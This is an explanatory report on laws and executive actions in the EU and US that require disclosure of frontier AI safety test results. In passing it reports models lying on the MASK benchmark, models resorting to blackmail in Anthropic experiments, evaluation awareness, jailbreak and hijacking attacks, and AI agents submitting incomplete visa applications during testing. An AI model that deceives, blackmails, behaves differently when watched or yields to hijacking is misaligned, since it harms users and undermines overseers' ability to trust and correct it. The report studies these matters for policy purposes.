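# Mandatory disclosure of safety test results for powerful AI models in EU and US law

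## Safety tests of AI models and who sees the results

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, mostly before release and sometimes during training. A safety test, which many sources call an evaluation, is any structured trial of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do, run to judge its risks. Until recently, developers alone decided whether anyone else saw the results. The European Union and several American states have now passed laws that require developers to give some of the results to a regulator, show them to an auditor, or publish them.

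These laws apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Most of the laws identify these models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. Training at 10^26 operations takes ten times as much computing. Compute is convenient for lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training starts, but it is a poor guide to what the finished model will do, so the model also has to be tested.

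### What the tests measure

The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, covers the main kinds of safety test. A model card, or system card, is the report that a developer publishes with a model, including some of its safety test results.

To test for dangerous capability, xAI gave Grok 4 questions about faults in biological laboratory protocols and problems in virology experiments. Grok 4, tested through the API that business customers use, scored 47% on the protocol questions and 60% on the virology questions, compared with 38.4% and 22.1% for human experts. xAI named expert-level biology as its area of highest concern. It cautioned that a high score means the model is more able to help with weapons development, but does not by itself mean greater risk, because an attacker would still have to get past the safeguards.

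Those safeguards are tested separately. xAI wrote thousands of requests for help with serious crimes, translated them into several languages, and had a second model judge whether Grok 4 refused. It then repeated the requests with "jailbreaks", wording designed to get around a model's refusals. Grok 4 answered almost none of the requests, with or without jailbreaks. On a different benchmark, where the model carries out harmful tasks with tools instead of answering questions, Grok 4 complied 14% of the time without any jailbreak. xAI still used the first set of requests to test a later model, according to its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026).

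A model can also behave badly when nobody asks it to. The MASK benchmark uses 1,000 questions to test whether a model lies. The tester records the model's answer in a situation where a lie would be useful, asks in a neutral setting what the model takes to be true, and compares the two. Grok 4 contradicted its own stated belief on 43% of the questions. Other behaviour tests give a model a goal and freedom to act. *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) describes experiments by the AI developer Anthropic in which leading models from several companies frequently resorted to blackmail when they had few options.

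All these figures depend on how much effort the tester put into bringing out the model's full ability. Researchers call this effort elicitation, and it can include better instructions, tools, more attempts and further training. xAI removed Grok 4's safeguards before the capability tests, because a model that refuses a virology question scores nothing on it even if it could have answered. Scores also depend on the setting: Grok 4 scored 60% on the virology questions through the API and 71% in the consumer app, and xAI does not explain the gap in its card. A developer that published only the lower figure would have understated the model's ability, even though the figure was accurate.

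*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lists full elicitation among developers' stated intentions. Developers can still choose how much effort to put into a test, however, and a reader usually cannot tell from the score how much they made. In a safeguards test, the effort goes into the attack, so a near-perfect refusal rate against weak jailbreaks is little evidence that the safeguards work. Behaviour tests have the further problem of evaluation awareness, where a model may recognise that it is being tested and act differently.

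### From a score to a release decision

A developer can use a test score to decide whether to release a model only if it has settled in advance what score would be too high. Developers write this down in a safety framework, a policy on which risks they test for and what they do when a model reaches a threshold. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) described how one should work. The developer defines each threshold by observations specific enough that different people with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached it, and commits beforehand to particular safeguards. When a model reaches the threshold, the developer puts those safeguards in place and assesses the remaining risk, or pauses if the safeguards are not ready. The UK government also suggested lower "buffer" thresholds, so that developers act before a model reaches the level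 that most concerns them.

xAI's framework of August 2025 had a very simple version of this. To guard against loss of control, xAI would release a model only if its dishonesty rate on MASK was below one in two. Grok 4, at 43%, passed. The following week xAI announced a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a rate of 71.9%, according to a postscript to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. xAI's case for releasing it anyway was that the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4 and that few people would use it as a general assistant. Those may be sensible reasons, but they were not in the criterion. In AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, another posting of the same essay, the watchdog had a more basic objection: MASK has almost nothing to do with the catastrophic failures that the threshold was supposed to prevent.

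Developers can also change the framework itself. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it would assess before release. It also said it would consider shipping a model that posed a "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

### Four readers

Regulators, independent evaluators, business customers and the public would each want different information from a test result. The UK government advised developers to give complete information to government authorities and progressively less to everyone else.

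The regulator can receive material that would be dangerous to publish, such as the technique used to elicit a hazardous ability from a model. It can compare developers with each other and ask why a test is missing. It can also impose a penalty if a statute gives it that power.

An independent evaluator is a person or body outside the developer that tests the model or checks the developer's claims. Evaluators learn little from a score alone. To repeat a test and check the developer's score, they need access to the model (preferably a version without safeguards), permission to train it further, and enough time to work.

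Business customers have narrower concerns. A firm that wants to connect Grok 4 to its email would look at the hijacking test, in which malicious tools and users try to divert the model from its task, for instance by getting it to leak private data. In xAI's test, 2% of those attacks succeeded. The firm can weigh that figure against the number of emails it handles and decide whether to add controls of its own.

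Journalists, researchers and voters mostly have to rely on what the developer publishes. They can still check whether a company kept its word, as AI Lab Watch did with Grok Code Fast 1, but only because xAI had published both the threshold and the score.

A developer can report safety test results to a government or publish them, and can do either without the other. An authority may therefore learn a great deal about a model without the public learning anything.

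### Voluntary publication, 2023 to 2025

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to the eight voluntary commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised to publish a report on every significant new model more powerful than the industry frontier of the time. The reports were to include safety evaluations, with results on dangerous capabilities "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". The companies promised only to "work toward" sharing information with governments. The commitments set no deadline for the reports. *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press story published by PBS, noted that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The White House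 called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

Sixteen companies, this time including xAI, made a second set of promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, commits each company to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds for intolerable risk. A company would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. The companies also promised to be publicly transparent about how they carried this out, except where publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They would share details too sensitive to publish with trusted actors, including their home governments, "as appropriate".

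That phrase left much unspecified. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) discussed what a developer might disclose at those stages, including which outside bodies it had hired to test a model and how many weeks they would have. Companies promised governments rather little in their own frameworks. Anthropic said it would notify a US government entity if a model needed stronger protections than its second safety level, while Google DeepMind "aims to share information" with authorities if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses unmitigated risk. Both promises appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025).

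In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how well companies had kept the 2023 promises. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored the 16 companies that had signed by the end of 2024 on what they had made public by then. The average was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company may have kept a promise without announcing it. The researchers' main criticism is that nobody had set up a way to check whether companies kept their promises.

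The best-known lapses came in 2025. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March without a model card, claiming that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". A spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn on 2 April that a card was "forthcoming", they reported a week later in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (2025). On 16 April Google published the six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), which promised a detailed technical report once the model series was generally available and separate reports on dangerous capabilities. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager" and suggested that Google might not have finished its testing. Google denied that it had broken any commitment.

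A longer report on Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared in late June, about three months after people could first use the model. According to the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents hosted at MIT, Google had by then judged that the model did not cross its thresholds for autonomy or for the reasoning that deception would require. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust". They asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish on a fixed timetable, and to name the outside bodies that test its models. Google replied that the UK's AI Security Institute and other third parties had tested Gemini 2.5 (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). If so, a government body had tested the model at a time when the public could not find out about the test.

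In April 2025, OpenAI said it would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's own reasoning models beat it on many benchmarks. This defence is fair under the wording of the 2023 commitments, which covered only models more powerful than the existing frontier. Yet OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose tests had found some risks below the company's threshold. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that outsiders could not know whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that threshold.

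xAI published nothing at all when it released Grok 4. The programmer Willison (2025) noticed the missing card on 10 July. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. xAI had never signed the White House commitments, though it had signed the Seoul ones. The card with the virology scores is dated 20 August. For about six weeks, then, people were using a model that beat human experts at troubleshooting virology experiments, and its maker had not told them so. The card describes filters against biological weapons requests without giving the date on which xAI switched them on.

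These cases all stemmed from gaps in the commitments. The White House text listed the topics a report should cover, but neither set of commitments set a deadline for reporting on a model, specified how detailed the report had to be, or included a penalty. Bankston argued in April 2025 that if developers kept falling short, lawmakers would have to write transparency requirements "that the companies can't shirk". Lord Browne of Ladyton, one of the British signatories, warned of a dangerous race if companies treated their commitments as optional. When California's governor signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to follow their own safety policies, Drew wrote in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that xAI should take heed. By the end of the year, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) included a statement that it complied with the law.

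AI companies were already familiar with much of what lawmakers went on to require. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared company documents with a draft of the EU code that developers can follow to meet their duties under the AI Act. It found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the draft's safety and security measures. The law mainly makes such practices mandatory, but developers who must disclose information do not always have to publish it. Under the EU code, they publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only when that is needed to reduce risks, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. What does each law make a developer disclose, and to whom? What can a reader infer about a model from a test result?

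## Federal executive action since 2023

On 30 October 2023, three months after the White House announced its first voluntary commitments from AI companies, President Joe Biden issued an executive order telling the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results. Executive orders direct federal agencies and can reach private companies only through powers that Congress has already given the president. A later president can revoke them. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his administration has since relied mainly on requests and agreements.

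### Executive Order 14110

Section 4.2 of Biden's order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The term means a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training). The model must also perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Commerce later gave examples of such tasks: helping non-experts to make biological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model with these capabilities counted even if it had safeguards meant to block their use.

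Nobody can apply that definition to a model that does not exist yet, so the order also set compute thresholds that would apply until Commerce chose its own conditions. Companies had to report on any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the model learned mainly from biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters that could in theory perform at least 10^20 operations per second had to report where the clusters were and how much computing power they had. At that rate, a cluster would need about 12 days to reach 10^26 operations.

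Developers had to report on three subjects:

- their current and planned training, including the physical and digital security around it;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected them (weights are the model's parameters, and a thief who copies them can run the model);
- the model's results in red-team tests, where people or programs try to make a model fail or cause harm, and what the company had done in response.

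The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four dangers: making biological weapons easier for non-state actors to obtain, discovering and exploiting software vulnerabilities, using software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The law firm Covington (2023) summarised section 4.2 as requiring red-teaming as well as reporting. That is a generous reading of the interim rule, which covered red-teaming "that the company has conducted", so a developer that had never tested for self-replication had no results to report on it.

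Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023), published the day Biden signed the executive order, described a duty to reveal safety test results to US agencies. Section 4.2 of the order did not require companies to show the results to anyone else. Publishing some of the required information, such as the protections around model weights, would have been unsafe. But the order also did not provide for a public summary of the test results, which a company could have written without revealing its security measures.

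### The Commerce Department's proposed rule

On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a single mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models. On 11 September, the bureau published a draft of a permanent system for comment in the Federal Register (2024).

Under the draft, a company would email the bureau every quarter, on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. The email would list any training run above 10^26 operations, and any purchase or construction of a large cluster, that the company planned for the next six months, but it would contain no test results. The bureau would reply with questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. The company would have 14 days to correct an incomplete answer. It would have seven days to respond to a request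 for clarification, but could ask for more time. A company that stopped doing anything reportable would have to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop sending the emails.

The questions had to address the order's three subjects and could go further. Commerce added a fourth subject, covering other information about a model's safety and reliability, or about "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security". The bureau presented this subject as a requirement of section 4.2, although the order lists only three. The broad wording would have let the bureau ask how much effort a company had put into elicitation, which a reader of a model card can't do.

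One weakness of the draft was that it tied the reporting schedule to training rather than release. The bureau had no deadline for sending its questions, and a company could release a model before receiving or answering them. A developer could therefore train a model, test it and start selling it between one exchange with the bureau and the next. The draft also gave the bureau no power to delay a release if it disliked the test results.

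Few companies would have had to report. The bureau estimated in September 2024 that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters, and noted that the training threshold was higher than the compute used to train "all or virtually all models in use". It estimated that reporting would take all respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), submitted on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to using computing thresholds to decide who reports. The bureau had asked for comments on the thresholds and expected to update them as the technology changed. It planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

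All answers would have been confidential. The bureau treats responses to such surveys as business secrets, and section 705 of the Defense Production Act forbids it to publish or disclose them unless the president determines that withholding them is contrary to the national defence. The regulator would therefore have been the only one of the four readers to benefit. The public, independent evaluators and business customers would not have learned a model's scores, or even which companies had reported.

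### The legal basis

Biden had no AI statute to rely on, so he used the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president ensure that American industry can meet national defence needs. The Act authorises the president to obtain information and require reports "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" where necessary or appropriate to administer it. This expressly includes information for studies of the industrial base's capacity to support national defence. For separate reports on foreigners who rent American computers to train large models, Biden relied on emergency economic powers.

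In the proposed rule, Commerce explained why AI safety tests fell within this power. Makers of aircraft, tanks, surveillance equipment and security software already use AI models, and foreign militaries are adopting the most powerful ones. Commerce said the government therefore needs to know which American companies are building such models. It needs to know how the companies have tested their models, because an unreliable model in a weapon could kill people by accident, and how well they protect them, because an enemy might disable or manipulate a model the military depends on. An adversary might also use the models to develop weapons, and the government may have to invest in defences.

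The first three of these arguments seem to concern ordinary questions about a supplier: who makes the product, whether it works, and whether someone can sabotage it. The last is less convincing, because whether a chatbot helps a terrorist to culture a pathogen has little to do with whether American industry can equip the army. Commerce argued that the answer would show where defence investment was needed, but that reasoning would let the government demand information about almost any dangerous product. The bureau's surveys usually cover employment, supply chains, finances, production and research.

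Critics could also object that the wider order's purposes went beyond national defence. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, noted that concerns about "societal harms" such as algorithmic discrimination and job losses had driven the order, while section 4.2 relied on a Cold War law on national defence. The objection applies more to the order as a whole than to section 4.2, whose four interim subjects mostly concern weapons, hacking and loss of control. But Commerce's definition of red-teaming included searching for "harmful or discriminatory outputs", so a company might have had to report results with no obvious military relevance.

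On balance, the Defense Production Act gave Commerce decent support for collecting information but much less for anything stronger. The Act's text mentions reports, which answers the complaint that Commerce was turning an occasional survey into a permanent duty. But the power to collect information would not have let Commerce set a passing score for safety tests or license models. Commerce never issued a final rule that a company could have challenged in court, so no judge decided how far the power went.

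### Revocation and voluntary testing agreements

In mid-November 2024, AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed the rule as a proposal. On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which contained the instruction on which the rule depended. Any information companies had given the government in the January 2024 survey stayed confidential.

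NIST's testing agreements survived because they did not depend on the reporting requirement in Biden's executive order. They are handled by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. In the first agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST access to their major new models before and after public release. This means the government can test the models itself, whereas under Biden's order it received the results of companies' own tests and had to trust their account of how thorough those tests were.

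A company can decline to sign such an agreement, however, and the public has no right to the findings. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, points out that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency on testing or include all frontier developers. If NIST found a dangerous ability that the developer had missed, the agreements would not guarantee that users heard about it.

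### The December 2025 order on state laws

State legislatures were passing their own reporting laws while no federal reporting duty was in force. Trump's December 2025 order sought to displace state AI laws that his administration considered burdensome. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telephone networks, to consider a federal "reporting and disclosure standard" for AI models.

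The order asked the FCC to consider a standard but required nothing of developers. It left open who would report, what they would report and whether the public would see it. The FCC would be an odd agency to supervise safety tests concerning biological weapons, and it would have to find authority over AI developers in statutes that Congress wrote for communications. A federal standard would appeal to companies facing several state laws because it would pre-empt, or override, those laws. If the federal standard were weak, the public could then receive less information than under the state laws.

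The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that the administration's next major order on AI, in June 2026, did not address a disclosure standard or a framework for pre-empting state laws. Both had been priorities six months earlier.

### Early access under the June 2026 order

In Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, Trump asked developers to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before giving access to "other trusted partners", which might be companies that run critical infrastructure. The government can use that time to look for ways to attack with the model, or defend against it, before many others have it. Developers who take part also let federal agencies help choose the partners.

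The order makes participation voluntary and expressly rules out licensing or advance approval of new models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an early unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory, and a version that Trump declined to sign in May gave the government 90 days. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) read the changes as an attempt to see what advanced models can do without setting up an approval process. Newsday reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, also welcomed it but complained that the administration was redoing something it had "hastily dismantled in its first year".

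The 2026 order only partly replaces Biden's. Biden's order covered biological weapons and self-replication as well as hacking, whereas the 2026 order judges models by their "advanced cyber capabilities". The National Security Agency, in consultation with other agencies, sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model" using a classified benchmark. Outsiders could check estimates of training compute against the earlier threshold of 10^26 operations, but because the new benchmark is secret, they can't tell whether a developer should have offered its model for review. Journalists therefore could not catch a company skipping the process in the way AI Lab Watch caught xAI missing its own threshold.

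Agencies met their 1 August deadline to work out the details, but the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* confirmed that it was complete and that officials would discuss it with industry the next day. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, described it as a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities. The White House had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Its demands are therefore publicly known only from the June order, under which developers who agree provide access to the model for up to 30 days.

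There are good reasons to classify parts of this. Publishing a benchmark that uses unpatched flaws in real systems would help attackers, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on a test they had seen. Neither reason applies to the length of the review, the list of participating companies or the number of models examined. Publishing those would at least show whether the framework was in use.

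The Congressional Research Service also warned that major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks. Federal systems would accumulate sensitive details about models, which would make those systems a target for hackers. Companies that take part may face detailed questions about their training data and red-team results, so the government could obtain some test results this way too, though no company has to volunteer them.

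### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Also in June 2026, a government directive compelled Anthropic to suspend two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Congressional Research Service described the directive as "requiring Anthropic to suspend access" to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, and suggested that Congress weigh it against the voluntary approach in Executive Order 14409. Its briefing did not identify the legal authority for the requirement or the test result that prompted it.

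The directive controlled access to a model and created no general duty to disclose, but it affects other developers' decisions about voluntary cooperation. A developer deciding whether to offer the government 30 days with its next model now knows that officials may act against a model they consider dangerous. It might cooperate to avoid a surprise after release, or hold back to avoid giving officials evidence for a suspension. A published threshold would make that choice easier because the developer would know in advance what could count against it.

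The Defense Department had already given Anthropic reason to be wary by labelling it a supply chain risk earlier in the year. The label barred defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology, and the company sued to overturn it. When Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that government involvement in choosing who gets early access could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Secrecy makes this harder to rule out because outsiders cannot check whether officials treat models with similar test results alike.

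### The September 2026 accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies signed an accord on "super intelligence", the administration's new official term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described the accord as voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", which gives regulators nothing to enforce.

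*Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), an article on the Czech news site iDNES.cz, listed the accord's four commitments. Each company would introduce robust internal controls to monitor what its AI can do, set up internal teams for the purpose, work with independent external auditors, and form an independent committee to oversee the teams. The list includes no promise to publish test results or send them to the government. The accord therefore commits companies to less disclosure than the White House commitments of 2023, which included public reports on significant new models.

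The accord's main addition is an auditor, who could rerun a developer's tests if given enough access. But each company hires its own auditor, whose findings may go only to the company's board. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force that Trump created to oversee AI, discussed having auditors report to corporate boards while officials could still verify compliance and pursue enforcement. "We're not just going to sit around and wait," he said of companies' accounts of their own work. He did not identify a law that would require an auditor to disclose its files.

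The administration met the signatories on 3 December to agree dates, according to a White House statement reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December, each company was to form its internal team, hire its auditor, and announce a process for controls that would stop models from accessing digital or technical systems "in unexpected ways". Minimum standards for the controls were due by 31 January 2027, and the companies would "aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

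These dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments, which had no deadline for reports. Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has announced a process, but they may not be able to tell whether it works, because the company does not have to release the monitoring results. The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards for controls, so at first they may have little to audit against except the companies' own plans.

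### Clayton's task force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. It was to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI.

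The first meeting produced no reporting duty, and the members did not discuss new laws or rules. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that they commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Clayton will help run a working group on the September accord. Another member, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, will build a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

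The task force's leaders had already told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Their first case involved Anthropic, whose AI agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing between May and August. On 17 October, Clayton cited the case as an example of why the task force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). He wants a timely and comprehensive process for companies and agencies to identify harm and coordinate their response.

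Incident reports and test results overlap in a case like this one, where the test itself went wrong, but they usually differ. A company could promptly report every hack and jailbreak and still withhold a worrying score on a biology test, because no incident has occurred. Mandatory incident reporting would also need a legal basis, as Biden's order did, and the reports would go to the government. Clayton spoke of a "candid and comprehensive" dialogue between officials and companies. Such candour may be easier in private, but the public would then depend on officials to pass on what it needed to know.

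In November the force urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Emergent is a software vendor, so its news page is a weak source on a change in federal policy. The idea is sensible enough, since a company that expects punishment for every report has a reason to dismiss incidents as too minor to report. Its effect would depend largely on whether the protection covered only the act of reporting or also any negligence that caused the incident.

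The task force intends to use existing laws for enforcement. Kupor said it would work with the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the 'Super Intelligence' task force will push AI*. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force as the main point of contact for Clayton's. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* summarises a memorandum that directs the department's task force to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI and to develop guidance on evaluating companies' compliance measures.

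Such guidance could encourage testing, because a company under investigation would want to show it had looked for the problem. But legal experts quoted by The News International cautioned that lawmakers did not write product-liability and anti-hacking laws with AI models in mind. Those laws mostly apply after someone has suffered harm or broken into a system. Prosecutors and claimants can then demand a developer's test results as evidence, months or years after the release decision the results were meant to inform.

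## What the EU AI Act requires and how it is enforced

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires developers of general-purpose models to record their test results and give them to regulators on request. American officials have sought similar disclosure through voluntary agreements and powers created for other purposes. The Act's duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but nobody could enforce them until 2 August 2026, when the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to demand information, examine models itself and fine companies. The Commission uses these powers through its AI Office. The Act applies to "providers", meaning companies that develop a model and put it on the EU market, including American and Chinese companies.

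### Which models fall into the top category

Article 51 places a model in the systemic-risk category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act's compute threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of the one in Biden's executive order, so the EU category covers models that the order would not have covered. The European Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, according to its published answers to questions about the Act.

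The Commission can also designate a model that used less computing. The criteria include the size of the model and its training data, the number of registered users, and how far the model can act on its own or use tools. A panel of independent scientists advises the Commission and can prompt a designation by sending it an alert, which only a simple majority of members must support, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

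Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will. Developers reserve computing capacity well in advance, so the notification can be due before there is a finished model to test. The Commission then learns that a powerful model is coming but little about what it can do. A provider may seek to avoid the systemic-risk classification by arguing that its model, exceptionally, poses no such risk despite the computing used to train it. It then has more reason to send test results, because the Commission can reject the argument if the evidence is weak.

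The Commission must publish a list of the models in the category, leaving out confidential business information. By contrast, the American reporting system would have kept even the companies' names secret.

### Test results in the provider's files

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation and keep it up to date. The documentation must include the model's "training and testing process and the results of its evaluation". Providers must give it to the AI Office or to national authorities "upon request". They do not have to file anything at release, so a provider that receives no request can comply with this article without disclosing the results. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from this duty unless the model poses systemic risk.

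Annex XI sets the minimum contents of the technical documentation in two sections. The first, which applies to all providers, requires a general description of the model, including its intended tasks, release date, architecture, number of parameters and licence. Providers must also describe how they trained the model, on what data, and with how much computing power and energy.

The second section applies only to models with systemic risk and contains most of the detail about testing. The provider must describe its evaluation strategy and results, including its criteria, metrics and method for finding the model's limitations. Where applicable, it must also describe in detail how it arranged red-teaming by its own staff or outsiders, how it adapted the model through further training, and how the software components fit together.

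A regulator with this file should be able to answer questions that a model card leaves open, such as why Grok 4 had two different virology scores. For a model covered by the second section of Annex XI, the AI Office could expect an explanation of how each score was produced. But the annex does not name the tests a provider must run, set a minimum effort for elicitation or fix a passing score. Providers may use public test protocols or other methods. Two companies could therefore submit complete files that are hard to compare.

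### What customers and the public receive

Businesses that build products on a general-purpose model get a different set of documents. Annex XII requires the provider to tell them what the model is for, how to connect it to other software, what formats it accepts and how much text it can take in at once. The provider must also describe the data used for training, testing and validation, including where it came from.

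Annex XII does not list safety test results. But the list is only a minimum, and Article 53 requires the documents to give businesses that build on the model a good understanding of its capabilities and limitations, so a customer could argue that some results belong there. The provider could reply that its results are trade secrets, which the same article protects. A firm that wanted to connect a model to its email would therefore have a clear right to know the maximum input length, but a much less certain right to know how often malicious emails hijacked the model in testing.

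The public gets even less information, because the only document that Article 53 requires a provider to publish is a summary of the content used to train the model. The provider must also have a policy for complying with copyright law, but under the article it does not have to publish it. According to *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*, a notice from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC), the summary lists the main data collections and explains the other sources. It is partly meant to help copyright holders exercise their rights.

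The training summary could help a novelist find out whether a developer had used her books, but it would not show whether the model helps people make a virus. Article 53 requires companies to publish this summary but not their safety test results, so releasing a powerful model without a safety report, as xAI did with Grok 4, would not in itself breach the article.

### Further duties for models with systemic risk

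Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models in the top category. They must:

- test the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including red-teaming, and document the red-teaming;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including risks that may stem from the model's development as well as its sale and use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, with possible corrective measures;
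- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission wants providers to address large-scale harms, including cyberattacks, incidents with biological, chemical or nuclear material, manipulation of people, violations of fundamental rights, and models that escape human control.

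The first duty partly makes up for the gaps in Annex XI, because a provider cannot skip a test to avoid documenting a worrying result. But "state of the art" is a loose standard in a field where methods change every few months. Most providers are likely to rely on the EU Code of Practice, whose signatories send the AI Office a Model Report. A provider that does not follow the code has to show in another way that it complies.

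Of the four duties in Article 55, only incident reporting requires a provider to contact the AI Office without being asked. It covers events such as deaths, serious damage to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure, but not a high score on a biological weapons test. A developer that does not follow the code could therefore learn that its model had become much more dangerous and have no duty under Article 55 to send the AI Office that result unless the office asked for it.

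### Confidentiality under Article 78

Article 78 restricts what the AI Office can do with the results once it has them. Officials, and anyone else who helps apply the Act, must protect trade secrets, source code, and public and national security, and must avoid compromising inspections and investigations. They may request only the data they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it.

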